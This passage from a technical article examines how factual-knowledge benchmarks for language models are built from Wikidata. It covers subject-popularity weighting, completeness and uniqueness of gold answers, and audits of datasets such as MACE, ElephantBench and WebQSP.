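where f is how often the subject's names occur in a sample of web text. Subjects with f above about 7.4 always pass, since the right-hand side can't be larger than that. Below this, the chance of passing falls with the logarithm of f, and a subject whose names never occur in the sample can't pass at all. The rule counts matching strings, so names that are also ordinary words have an advantage. PopQA asks about a film called *Black* and a magazine called *Unknown*, whose names occur constantly in text about other things.

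If entries for most Nigerian writers have hardly any qualifiers, a filter that requires a start date will remove a much larger share of their facts than of British writers' facts. The exact loss is unknown because the score that Nwachukwu and colleagues calculated covers qualifiers of every kind, not just dates. TempReason's minimum of three dated facts also removes anyone with a short or poorly recorded career.

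A subject that fails one of these filters is likely to fail others, since an entry without dates often lacks labels and articles too. Benchmark makers who apply several filters therefore select people who are more alike than those in Wikidata as a whole, and Wikidata's selection is already narrow.

### How weights determine the score

The mix of subjects affects the result even if no model changes. Suppose that a benchmark's questions fall into groups, such as famous, middling and obscure subjects. Let w_g be the share of questions in group g, and a_g the model's accuracy on them. The overall score S is then a weighted mean:

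```
S = Σ w_g × a_g,   where the weights w_g add up to 1
```

Take a model A that answers 0.9 of the questions about famous subjects correctly, 0.6 about middling ones and 0.2 about obscure ones. If 70% of the questions concern famous subjects, 20% middling and 10% obscure ones, its score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.77. The table adds two other mixes and a second model, B, with accuracies of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.1:

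| Weights (famous, middling, obscure) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 0.05, 0.15, 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.204 |

Model A's score ranges from 0.295 to 0.77 even though its knowledge doesn't change. The ranking of the models also changes, with B winning on the benchmark with mostly famous subjects and losing on the other two.

In PopQA's published results, GPT-3 answered 35% of all questions correctly, but only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least-read subjects. It therefore got about 41% of the other 10,000 or so right. If the least-read subjects had supplied 90% of the questions instead of 28%, its overall score would have been about 21%.

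The right weights depend on what the score is for. A score meant to estimate how often a chatbot will answer its users correctly should weight each group by how often people ask about it, which would give famous subjects a large share of the weight. Page views can approximate how often people ask, but they reflect what people look up in an encyclopedia, which may differ from what they ask a chatbot.

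A measure of how much of a knowledge base a model could replace should count every subject once, so obscure subjects would make up almost all of the score. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing what models learn from their training text, sorts the subjects in Wikipedia into "head", "torso" and "tail" by how many links point to them. The torso and tail together make up 99.7%. Famous subjects are then only 0.3% of the total, so even a weight of 0.05 for them is far too high.

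Weighting every group equally doesn't match any real population of questions or subjects, but it is useful for checking whether a change to a model, such as adding a search tool, helps with every group. PopQA oversamples popular subjects for a related reason, to have enough of them to compare with obscure ones. GPT-3's 35% accuracy on PopQA is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of either its usefulness or the share of Wikidata's facts it can recall. The accuracy for each group is more informative, because readers can weight the groups themselves.

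The same arithmetic applies to relations, countries and periods. PopQA stops adding triples for a relation once it has 2,000, which limits the weight of common relations such as occupation. Its relations also include place of birth, film director and capital, but not "position held", "award received" or "employer". Those three have a weight of zero, so a PopQA score is not evidence about what a model knows of people's offices, prizes or employers.

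### What popularity predicts

PopQA made popularity a standard way to break down such results. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the paper that introduced PopQA, measured a subject's popularity by its page views because counting mentions in the training text would have taken a lot of computation, and because OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of page views for almost every relation. The correlation was about 0.4 for GPT-3's davinci-003 and about 0.1 for a small model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

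Larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the least-read subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters answered 15% and 16% of questions correctly, slightly below davinci-003's score. The paper concluded that making models larger, within practical limits, would not greatly improve their recall of obscure facts.

Newer results suggest that model size matters more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of obscurity and draws most of the hard ones from Wikidata and from records of computer scientists. Across 93 open models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the logarithm of a model's size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores. The study detected no improvement in newer models over older ones of the same size. This suggests that models need more parameters to store more rare facts, and that better training methods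 do little to reduce the number needed.

The close fit is partly due to how the questions were chosen. Any question that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong was dropped, on the grounds that such questions tend to be ambiguous. This also removed questions on which larger models really do worse, so 91% is probably too high. But the filter can't account for the whole effect, because large models would still fail the hard questions if size didn't help them answer questions about obscure facts.

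Popularity still affects how well recent models recall facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that Gemini 3 Pro, without step-by-step reasoning, recalled 63% of the facts it had stored from little-read Wikipedia pages and 85% of those from much-read ones.

Page views are a fair but rough measure of how familiar a model is with a subject. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) compared them with the probability that 22 models gave to each name without any context. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.85. Page views are therefore good enough for sorting thousands of subjects into groups, but there are many individual exceptions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports similar exceptions for citation counts. A model may recognise only one of two researchers with similar counts, and models recognise researchers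 known for work with broad impact more often than those whose citations are spread over many minor papers.

### Subjects that Wikipedia lacks

All these groups contain only subjects that the knowledge base includes. To find subjects outside it, Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia from memory. The model started with an article on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and followed the links in each article to new subjects, until it had written about a million articles. A filter removed general terms such as "engineer" and merged duplicates.

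Wikipedia had an article on only 567 of 1,000 randomly chosen subjects (56.7%). The share fell from 92% for subjects two links away from the starting point, Bush, to 51% for those six links away. Most of the million articles are many links away, so the 56.7% figure depends partly on how long the procedure ran.

The result applies most directly to benchmarks that require a Wikipedia article, as BeQu does. Such benchmarks can test at most two fifths of the subjects that GPT-5-mini brought up. Benchmarks confined to Wikidata are also limited, though perhaps less so, because Wikidata has entries for many things without a Wikipedia article. Their scores should not be generalized to everything a model might write about.

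The missing subjects also differ between models. Saeed and Razniewski also ran the procedure with a Llama and a DeepSeek model and compared the first 120,000 subjects from each of the three models. Only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three lists, so a single list of test subjects can't represent what each model tends to write about. The models' knowledge may overlap more than their lists do, because a model may be able to give facts about many subjects that aren't in its list.

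GPT-5-mini may have invented some of the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia article. Saeed and Razniewski searched 133 selected websites for evidence and found usable pages for 311 of them. Another language model compared GPT-5-mini's claims about these subjects with the pages. The pages supported 57.6% of the claims, contradicted 0.6% and were inconclusive on 41.8%. The same websites supported 56.5% of the claims about a random sample of all subjects. Where evidence existed, claims about subjects without an article were therefore supported about as often as claims about subjects in general. There is no such evidence for the other 122 subjects, which may include any invented ones.

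The gap is difficult to close by adding questions because each question needs a gold answer. For two fifths of the claims, a search of 133 websites could not establish whether the model was right.

### The dispute over obscure facts

Benchmark makers disagree about how many of Wikidata's obscure facts to include. Wiland and colleagues count rare entries among LAMA's faults. Random sampling from Wikidata brings in subjects such as Umber Island and Brooklyn Island, two small islands near Antarctica that probably appear in hardly any text outside encyclopedias. Wiland and colleagues think questions about such subjects unfairly favour models trained on Wikipedia. BEAR's preference for subjects with pages in many languages is meant to limit the test to facts that a model could have learned from other sources.

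*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* can separate strong models only with its harder questions, because they all know the answers to the easiest ones. Knowledge bases are especially useful for writing those harder questions. When GPT-5 wrote candidate questions for the benchmark, about 82% ended up in the two easiest tiers, whatever difficulty it was told to aim for. Wikidata can supply many facts that a model doesn't know and so couldn't write questions about.

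The paper's own model of the tiers explains much of the disagreement. It describes accuracy in tier i as an S-shaped curve:

```
T_i(N) = L_i / (1 + exp(−k_i × (log N − m_i)))
```

Here N is the number of parameters and L_i is the highest accuracy that models reach in the tier. The midpoint m_i is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L_i, and k_i sets how steeply accuracy rises. Nearly all models far below the midpoint score close to zero and nearly all those far above it score close to L_i, so a tier separates models of different sizes only near its midpoint. More obscure tiers have midpoints at larger model sizes.

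A fact can therefore be noise for one set of models and informative for another. The models tested on BEAR ranged from BERT to Llama 2, all much smaller than the largest in the newer study. For most of them, questions about rare subjects would fall on the flat lower part of the curve, where score differences come mainly from lucky guesses and faulty gold answers. Today's largest models have reached the steep part for many of the same facts, but some facts remain too obscure even for them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also tests models on computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations, and a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably give a scientist's research field and one real piece of their work.

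The objection about Wikipedia applies even to models of the same size. Two such models may differ on Umber Island only because Wikipedia appeared more often in the training of one of them. That difference matters to a user who wants to know which model has the facts. But it comes from the training data, so a benchmark used to compare two model designs should either leave out such questions or compare models trained on the same text.

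## What makes an answer set true, complete and unique

Once a benchmark maker has chosen relations, templates and subjects, a query supplies the gold answer set for each question. The set inherits the gaps and errors of the knowledge base. Let G be the gold answer set, and let W be the set of all answers that are correct in the world at the date the question asks about. There are four separate demands on G:

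| Demand | Condition | Result of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| True | Every answer in G is also in W | A wrong answer earns the point |
| Complete | Every answer in W is also in G | Some right answers lose the point |
| Unique, if the question expects one answer | W has exactly one member | Several answers are right, although the wording implies one |
| Current | G describes the date that the question asks about | An answer from another period earns the point |

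In 1992, Lee Anna Clark had posts at both Southern Methodist University and the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. If a question asks for her employer that year, a gold answer set that lists only Southern Methodist is true but incomplete. Adding the medical center makes the set complete, but the question still has two correct answers, so the benchmark's maker can get a unique answer only by changing the question.

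For questions about offices and jobs, the set of true answers (W) changes over time unless the question gives a date. Even with a date, the set of answers taken from the knowledge base (G) may change when editors correct the entry.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) compares a knowledge base with an ideal one that contains every true statement. Recall is the share of these statements that the real knowledge base stores, and "complete" applies only where nothing is missing. A gold answer set has to be complete in this strict sense, because a single missing answer can cause a correct response to be marked wrong.

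For some relations, it is hard to define what even an ideal knowledge base should contain. Razniewski and colleagues ask whether a high-school award counts as an award, and whether a person who turns down a prize has still won it. Jean-Paul Sartre declined the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1964, so a benchmark maker has to decide whether he "received" it before anyone can judge whether a list of his awards is complete.

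### Why a missing fact may still be true

The closed-world assumption treats every statement missing from a knowledge base as false. It suits a company's staff database or a professional sports league's membership lists, because somebody records every case as part of their job. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a small knowledge base that lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland and has nothing about Australia. Under the closed-world assumption she was not an Australian citizen, whereas under the open-world assumption it is unknown whether she was.

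The closed-world assumption fails badly for employers. Wikidata lists an employer for only 9.7% of the Bundestag speakers that Haider and colleagues studied, so the assumption would imply that about nine in ten never had one. It also fails for awards, though the failure is harder to see because many people never win any. Suppose Curie won 37 awards and a knowledge base lists two. Its recall for her awards is 2/37, or about 5.4%, and a model that named any of the other 35 would be marked wrong.

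Benchmark makers can't adopt the open-world assumption instead, because they could then never mark an unlisted answer wrong. Most in effect rely on a compromise called the partial completeness assumption: if a knowledge base has at least one object for a subject and relation, it has them all. They write questions only about subjects with a stored object, and count any answer that isn't stored as an error.

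This compromise is safe for a relation that allows only one object. For example, if the stored place of birth is true, the list of birthplaces is complete. For other relations, researchers have looked for indirect signs of completeness, such as a long Wikipedia article about the subject or a list that has stopped growing. Razniewski and colleagues report that a method combining such signs predicted completeness with F1 scores (which penalise both false alarms and misses) of 90 to 100% for nine of ten relations. The exception was "spouse", which Gekhman and colleagues and Cheang and colleagues both kept for their tests.

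### Why one stored answer doesn't prove uniqueness

Many benchmark makers keep a question only if its query returns exactly one object, and LiveSearchBench, a benchmark built from recent changes to Wikidata, automates this check. The check establishes how many objects the knowledge base stores, which can differ from the number in the world. Suppose that a person had two employers and that Wikidata records each of them independently with probability 0.7:

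```
both recorded:   0.7 × 0.7                = 0.49
only one:        0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7    = 0.42
neither:         0.3 × 0.3                = 0.09
```

For people with two employers, the query returns exactly one employer 42% of the time, and every question written from such a result has an incomplete gold answer set. The filter also rejects the 49% of cases in which the record is complete, so it keeps only the people in this group whose records are incomplete.

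The problem is worse for people with thin entries:

| Chance that Wikidata records each employer | Chance that it lists exactly one of the two | The same, among people with at least one listed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 18% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 46% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 82% |

The share of faulty questions in a benchmark also depends on how many people actually had only one employer. If half had one and half had two, and each employer had a 0.7 probability of being recorded, the filter would correctly accept 35% of all the people and wrongly accept 21%. About three in eight of the resulting questions would then have an incomplete gold answer set.

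Real records are unlikely to be independent. An editor who copies a curriculum vitae enters both jobs at once, which makes single entries rarer than calculated. But one employer may be much easier to find than the other. With probabilities of 0.95 and 0.45, which still average 0.7, the chance of exactly one entry rises to about 54%.

Such gaps can lower the score of a model that has learned more facts. If a model has learned both employers and names each equally often, half of its answers to these questions are marked wrong, although all of them are correct. A model that has learned only the recorded employer gets full marks. Further queries to the same knowledge base can't reveal the gaps, so the benchmark's maker needs outside evidence, such as a curriculum vitae or an official list.

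### How MACE tries to get complete lists

A prize committee usually publishes an official list of its winners, but nobody keeps a full register of the prizes that Maya Angelou won. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, use this in their benchmark MACE, where questions about awards and political offices name the award or office and ask for a person. MACE has 12,000 questions in six domains: awards, political offices, regions, rivers, languages and types of number. Each domain has 500 questions with one correct answer, 500 with two, 500 with four and 500 with six.

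The template for awards is "Name one person who received [award] between [year] and [year]." For offices it is "Name one person who officially assumed the office of [office] between [year] and [year]." Widening the range of years allows more correct answers without changing the rest of the wording. For instance, Kaarlo Juho Ståhlberg and Lauri Kristian Relander are both accepted answers to a question about a president of Finland who took office between 1919 and 1925. The answers also stay current because the range excludes later presidents.

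Wang and colleagues took most of their facts from Wikidata and then looked for signs that each list was complete. They first removed awards and offices whose Wikipedia pages had few readers, and kept at most 5,000 in each domain. Next they removed entries with missing labels or other defects and applied a rule for each domain. An award needed one winner a year, an unbroken run of years and at least three winners in total. An office needed one holder a year and at least ten recorded years. Finally, human annotators checked what was left.

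| Stage | Awards | Offices |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved from Wikidata | 8,422 | 7,306 |
| After the popularity filter | 4,168 | 5,000 |
| After the checks for defects and completeness | 206 | 289 |
| After manual checking | 175 | 159 |

About 2% of the awards and offices survived. The steepest loss came at the third stage, but Wang and colleagues report a single count for defects and completeness, so we can't tell how many awards they dropped because of shared prizes. The manual check removed 15% of the remaining awards and 45% of the remaining offices, so the automatic rules seem a much weaker sign of quality for offices than for awards.

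Two annotators independently checked whether the facts in each domain were true, the lists were complete and the labels matched the entries. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This shows that they applied the instructions in the same way. It is weaker evidence that the lists are complete, because both annotators compared the facts with Wikidata's own dates and descriptions and could have missed the same names.

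The team then checked random samples of 50 entries per domain until a round had no errors in any domain, which took two rounds. But even if 3% of a domain's entries were faulty, a sample of 50 would contain no faulty entries about one time in five.

Some of the published answer sets are incomplete. The accepted answers to a question about vice-presidents of Tanzania who took office between 2010 and 2021 include Mohamed Gharib Bilal and Philip Mpango but not Samia Suluhu Hassan, who became vice-president in 2015 and president in 2021. Those for a similar question about directors of the Mossad from 1949 to 1968 include Reuven Shiloah and Zvi Zamir but not Isser Harel or Meir Amit, who served between them. These cases don't show how common the fault is, but they are consistent with a weakness in the rule for offices, which requires ten recorded years but not consecutive ones. A rule like the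 one for awards would be hard to apply, since most offices don't change hands every year and a gap may just be a long term. Each of the 159 offices supplies about 13 questions on average, so one missing person can make several answer sets incomplete.

The rules make MACE more reliable but narrow its sample. They exclude the Nobel Prize in Physics, which several people often share, and seats in a parliament, which many people hold at once. Many of the remaining awards are sports prizes, such as the WNBA Most Improved Player Award. A MACE score is therefore better evidence about well-known prizes with a single winner than about awards in general.

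### More correct answers, higher scores

MACE tests how a model's accuracy and confidence change with the number of correct answers. The results below are for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, averaged over the six domains:

| Correct answers | Accuracy | Confidence the model states | Confidence from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0% | 94.8% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 55.4% | 94.7% | 48.9% |
| 4 | 59.9% | 93.1% | 40.2% |
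| 6 | 61.7% | 92.3% | 35.9% |

Accuracy rises with the number of correct answers because the model has more ways to be right. Wang and colleagues measured agreement by asking each question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up. Agreement falls because the model divides its responses among several correct answers. The confidence it states in words falls only slightly and stays far above its accuracy. When the model had to list several candidates with a confidence for each, its highest stated confidence fell much further, from 81.9% to 56.9%.

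As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, agreement among sampled answers fell by 15.4 percentage points for the larger Llama model and by 5.6 for the version with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to that model knowing more of the correct answers. To correct for this, they add up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of relying on the most common one. On the full mix of questions, their method gave a correct answer a 76.7% chance of getting a higher confidence than an incorrect one, a small gain over the 75.3% for agreement.

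The rise in accuracy matters more for other benchmarks. A model can score nearly 14 points higher on one set of questions than on another just because the first accepts six answers per question and the second accepts one. A benchmark maker who compares scores on questions about awards and offices, or about different countries, should check that the questions have similar numbers of correct answers.

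### Acting holders, shared prizes and overlapping jobs

Some questions remain difficult even with a perfect list, because the maker has to decide what the relation covers. Patrick Shanahan was acting US secretary of defense from January to June 2019. If a question asks who was secretary of defense that March, "Patrick Shanahan" and "nobody, the post was vacant" are both defensible answers. The word "officially" in MACE's template suggests that acting holders don't count, but a reader could take it either way. Hossain and colleagues, who require each term to begin where the previous one ends, would drop this case if Wikidata had no entry for Shanahan's months in charge, and keep it if Wikidata listed him like any other secretary. It is safest to make the choice explicit in the question, for example "Who was the Senate-confirmed secretary of defense?", and to ask about a month when there was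 one.

A question about a shared prize can have more than one correct answer, whether it asks for the winner or the award. Marie Curie shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, so "Who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903?" has three correct names. A benchmark maker can require all three or accept any one, but accepting any one gives full marks to a model that knows only the most famous winner. Asking which award Marie Curie received in 1903 avoids the problem of sharing, but that question also has more than one correct answer because she received the Davy Medal the same year.

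MACE avoids most such cases by excluding prizes with several winners a year, although the paper illustrates its findings with the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared. The rule counts the winners in Wikidata, so it misses shared prizes for which Wikidata lists only one winner. MACE lists Rocky Marciano as the only recipient of *The Ring* magazine's Fight of the Year award in 1952. The award honours a fight, so his opponent, Jersey Joe Walcott, has an equal claim to it.

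Specifying a date doesn't leave a single answer when a person's jobs overlap, as in Clark's case. The benchmark's maker could decide that a graduate-faculty appointment is not employment, which would leave one answer, but Wikidata's entries may not contain enough detail to apply that distinction to thousands of people. Wording the question as "Name one employer" is fair to a model that gives either answer, but the gold answer set still has to contain both.

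### When good sources disagree

A complete list of answers is also hard to define when reputable sources give different values for the same fact. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ElephantBench, a benchmark built from such disagreements between web pages. Anyone who writes questions from a knowledge base such as Wikidata faces the same choice about which answers to accept.

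Among pages that a quality filter would normally remove from training data, a language model found pairs that gave incompatible values for the same attribute of the same subject. Another model wrote 8,254 questions from 4,127 conflicts. A search program then looked for independent support for each value, and human reviewers checked the evidence. This left 1,094 questions about 402 underlying disagreements.

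The models answered from memory. Their instructions told them to give every value they remembered if reputable sources differed. Pan and colleagues sorted the responses into three groups:

- **Complete recall:** the response contains every accepted answer and no wrong one.
- **Partial recall:** it contains at least one accepted answer but not all of them, and no wrong one.
- **Failed recall:** it contains no accepted answer, or it contains a wrong one.

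| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion parameters | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi-K3 had the highest complete recall of the 32 models, at 52%. It would score about 98% if either answer were enough, so the result depends heavily on the rule for accepting answers. On 18.8% of the questions, no model gave every accepted answer. Models did better when the less common value appeared in more documents of a public training corpus, which suggests that they often miss it because it was rare in their training data. But this is a correlation, and most of these models were trained on a different corpus.

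A model can have the fact right and still get only partial recall. One question asks what birth date sources reported for Mother Teresa, and the accepted answers are 26 and 27 August 1910. Models that gave both often explained that she was born on the 26th and baptised on the 27th. A model that gives only the 26th has her birthday right but gets partial recall. Another question concerns the first vote on New Zealand's same-sex marriage bill, where early reports gave 78 votes in favour and the corrected count was 80. A model that gives only the corrected count also gets partial recall.

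ElephantBench thus requires only that a credible source reported an answer, not that the answer is true. This is fair because its questions usually ask what "was reported". Pan and colleagues acknowledge that an accepted answer may repeat a source's error. But some of the disagreements between sources are doubtful. For the tax-evasion case against the designers Dolce and Gabbana, the accepted answers are "active jail sentence" and "suspended sentence". The page behind the first answer reported a year and eight months in jail, and the page behind the second reported 20 months, suspended. The lengths are the same, so the first page may have left out that the sentence was suspended.

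An answer set may be incomplete even when it has two accepted answers. ElephantBench accepts 1974 and 1976 for the founding of Grameen Bank, but the lending project became an independent bank in 1983, so a model that answers "1983" would fail despite giving a defensible answer. None of the 32 models achieved complete recall on this question, and five failed it.

Pan and colleagues also had a language model classify the causes of disagreement. Average complete recall was 38.9% where sources used different measurements or estimates, 30.5% where they used different definitions, and about 18% each for differences over timing and plain conflicts between reports. More precise wording could settle many disagreements over definitions or timing. For example, "On what date was Mother Teresa baptised?" has one answer, as does a question about when Grameen became an independent bank.

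When sources conflict, a Wikidata query can hide the dispute. If editors have stored both values and marked one as preferred, a query for only the best-ranked statements misses the other, and the question passes a uniqueness check. To find the conflict, the benchmark maker has to retrieve the normal-ranked statements as well, and can then drop the question, accept both values, or name a source in the wording so that only one value is correct.

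## Checking and marking the answers

A benchmark can mark a correct answer as incorrect either because the gold answer set is wrong or because the marking program fails to recognise what the model wrote.

### Five ways to check a gold answer

The table lists the usual checks, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the query | Broken queries, and answers that editors have changed since the snapshot | Errors and gaps in the knowledge base |
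| Looking for subject and object in a Wikipedia article | Facts that the article doesn't support | Other correct answers, and articles that mention both names for unrelated reasons |
| Filtering by web search | Questions with several answers or an unclear subject | Errors that websites have copied from one another |
| Using a language model as critic | Bad wording, and answers that don't fit the question | Errors about facts that the critic doesn't know |
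| Asking human annotators | Questions that misstate a fact | Answers that nobody thought to look for |

Rerunning a query takes almost no effort. *DRBENCHER* (Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian, 2026) uses a similar check in a program that writes questions for AI agents. A typical question describes a mountain without naming it and asks for a figure that depends on its height. The program calculates each gold answer twice and drops the question if the results differ. This shows that the calculation is repeatable, but a wrong height would produce the same wrong answer both times. The benchmark's maker has to repeat the calculation later with fresh data to find outdated answers, which Lee and colleagues suggest as an improvement.

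*Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (Ma, Rayeed and colleagues, 2026) applied the Wikipedia check to InfoSeek, a benchmark of questions about pictures. InfoSeek's answers come from Wikidata, but the systems being tested search Wikipedia. A language model read each subject's Wikipedia article and found no support for about 22% of the answers. For example, the article on the Wright Brothers National Memorial didn't give the expected elevation of 10 feet. The figure was about 1% for E-VQA, a similar benchmark whose questions were written from Wikipedia text.

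An answer without support may still be true, because articles are incomplete. InfoSeek's unsupported answers are unfair mainly because a system can't find them in the text it has to search. They would be less of a problem in a closed-book test. Ma and colleagues removed an answer as unsupported only if a second model also found no support, and after further repairs they kept 58,285 of 71,335 questions. A cruder check looks only for both names on the page. It would accept a false statement that Obama was a Supreme Court justice, because his article mentions the court.

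*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* filtered questions by web search. The questions came from Wikipedia text instead of triples, but the method would also work for template questions. A language model with access to Google Search answered each question, and the researchers dropped a fact if the model gave several answers or needed clarification on any question about it. About 2,200 of 5,000 candidate facts survived. A manual check then removed fewer than 2% of these, so the filter left few faults that the team could find by hand. The filter probably removed facts about obscure subjects most often, because they are harder to confirm online.

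A language model can also judge a question directly. *MTA-Agent* (2026), which describes how to build questions for search systems, gives GPT-5.1 each question and answer with the source text. The model has to confirm, among other things, that the text supports the answer, that no other answer is possible and that the answer won't change over time. It can use the text to check that the answer is supported. But it has to rely on its memory to rule out other answers, because a page about one prizewinner may not mention that somebody else shared the prize. That check is therefore likely to be weakest on obscure facts.

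Critics may be most useful where a model and a gold answer disagree. *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026) studied a benchmark for programs that extract facts from documents. It sampled cases where such a program and the gold label linked the same name to different entries in the knowledge base. Two language models judged the gold link wrong in about 65% of the cases for one program and 63% for another. The sample included only disputed links, so the benchmark's overall error rate could be much lower.

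Human annotators cost the most and can still disagree. MACE's two annotators agreed closely, but Lee and colleagues used seven experts, each with more than five years' experience, and pairs of them agreed on only 76.1% of 159 questions. Since most questions were valid, two people who each rejected a quarter of them at random would have agreed on about 62%. Most of the 38 disagreements were about whether a question overstated a fact or described more than one thing, and only four were about outdated data. The first author reviewed the annotations and made the final decisions.

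The annotators' instructions also matter. Lee and colleagues showed annotators the gold answer, which makes it easy to approve a plausible error. Ma and colleagues had two people answer the repaired questions using only the evidence, and they got 91.5% of 200 InfoSeek questions right. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a way to find correct answers that the gold set lacks. The researchers collected the original gold answers and those from several systems, then sorted each one into "match", "debatable" or "no match". This can find a missing answer only if at least one system gave it.

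### An audit of 16 datasets

*Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checked more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 datasets for question answering over knowledge bases. The sample included 100 questions from WebQSP and 300 from CWQ, the two datasets most used in this field, and 60 from each of the others. Two annotators reviewed each pair independently, then discussed their disagreements. On average, they judged 57% of the pairs correct. The table shows six results, with 95% intervals for random samples of these sizes.

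| Dataset | How its makers wrote the questions | Sample | Correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP | Collected from Google's search suggestions | 100 | 52% | 42–62% |
| CWQ | Generated from WebQSP, then reworded by people | 300 | 49.33% | 44–55% |
| GraphQuestions | Filled in templates | 60 | 70% | 58–82% |
| LC-QuAD 1.0 and 2.0 | Filled in templates, then had people reword them | 60 | 38.34% | 26–51% |
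| SimpleDBpediaQA | Moved SimpleQuestions to another knowledge base | 60 | 43.33% | 31–56% |
| Dynamic-KGQA | Had a language model write them | 60 | 45% | 32–58% |

The faults that Zhang and colleagues found include:

- **Wrong answers.** WebQSP asks "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" and expects "2005". Dynamic-KGQA asks for an actor who starred in *The Hospital* and was born in the same country as Albert Einstein. Its answer is George C. Scott, who was born in the United States.
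- **Outdated answers.** WebQSP's answer to "Who is the president of Peru now?" is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.
- **Incomplete answers.** GraphQuestions asks which heraldic supporters the British coat of arms includes. It accepts the lion but not the unicorn.
- **Ambiguous questions.** "What does George Wilson do for a living?" could refer to several athletes or to a character in *The Great Gatsby*.
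- **Questions without a factual answer.** One of WebQSP's questions is "What to do today in Atlanta with kids?"

The auditors' corrections can also be incomplete. One question asks when Michael Jordan returned to the NBA, and its gold answer is 1984, the year of his debut. Zhang and colleagues correct this to 1995, but Jordan retired again and returned a second time in 2001.

The results for individual datasets are imprecise. For Dynamic-KGQA, the margin of error is about 13 points either way:

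```
1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 60) ≈ 0.126
```

Its 45% is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from about a third to well over half. The samples are also too small for most comparisons. The audit gives QALD-9, a hand-written dataset, 61.67%, but with samples of 60, the 17-point gap could be due to chance.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. MetaQA, a dataset about films, has a correctness rate of 20% in the results table and 25% in the text. FreeBaseQA's rate of 98.67% can't come from 60 questions, because 59 correct answers would give 98.33% and 60 would give 100%. The table's 15 rows, one of which combines two versions of LC-QuAD, average about 56%, not the published 57%. These discrepancies are too small to affect the conclusion that many of the answers are faulty, but they are a reason not to rely on any single row.

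The audit also counts outdated answers as wrong. WebQSP was published in 2016, and Humala was president until July of that year, so his name may have been correct when somebody entered it. The 52% therefore measures how suitable WebQSP was for testing models in 2025, and the dataset's annotators may have made far fewer mistakes than that figure suggests.

The 57% also can't be used to estimate the error rate of template questions. People typed WebQSP's questions into a search engine, and FreeBaseQA consists of trivia questions that its makers matched to Freebase. SimpleDBpediaQA started from questions that annotators wrote for Freebase, so some of its errors may come from the move to a different knowledge base. GraphQuestions is more like the benchmarks described above, and its 70% is among the better results, but one sample of 60 is weak evidence about templates in general.

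### What automatic checks let through

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called KGQAGen, which has a language model write questions and then checks the answers with queries:

1. The program starts from an important Wikipedia topic, such as the Nobel Prize, and retrieves about 15 neighbouring things from Wikidata with the facts that link them.
2. GPT-4.1 decides whether these facts are enough for a question that requires at least two linked facts. If not, it picks things to explore further, and the program adds some of their neighbours.
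3. Once there are enough facts, GPT-4.1 writes a question, its answer set and a SPARQL query, and lists the facts that support the answer.
4. The program runs the query on Wikidata and keeps the question if the results match the answer set.
5. If they don't match, a smaller model revises the query, up to three times. The program discards the question if the results still don't match.

The instructions to GPT-4.1 include an example question whose answer is the journal *Astronomy and Astrophysics*, identified by its publisher, its editor and its predecessor, *Zeitschrift für Astrophysik*. KGQAGen produced 15,451 questions and kept 10,787. Zhang and colleagues checked 300 of these by hand and found 289 correct, or 96.3%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

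KGQAGen did far better than the older datasets, but the comparison favours it because its facts came from a recent copy of Wikidata, so its answers had little time to become outdated, and because its own developers checked them. The stored queries should help in future, because anyone can rerun them to find the answers that have changed.

The 11 faulty questions show the limits of a query check. One asks which artist created a work that depicts the transit of Mercury, but the gold answer is the painting, *Mercury Passing Before the Sun*, instead of the artist, Giacomo Balla. GPT-4.1 had written both the answer and the query, so the two could match without fitting the question. Two other questions gave away their answers, and two more contained errors from Wikidata.

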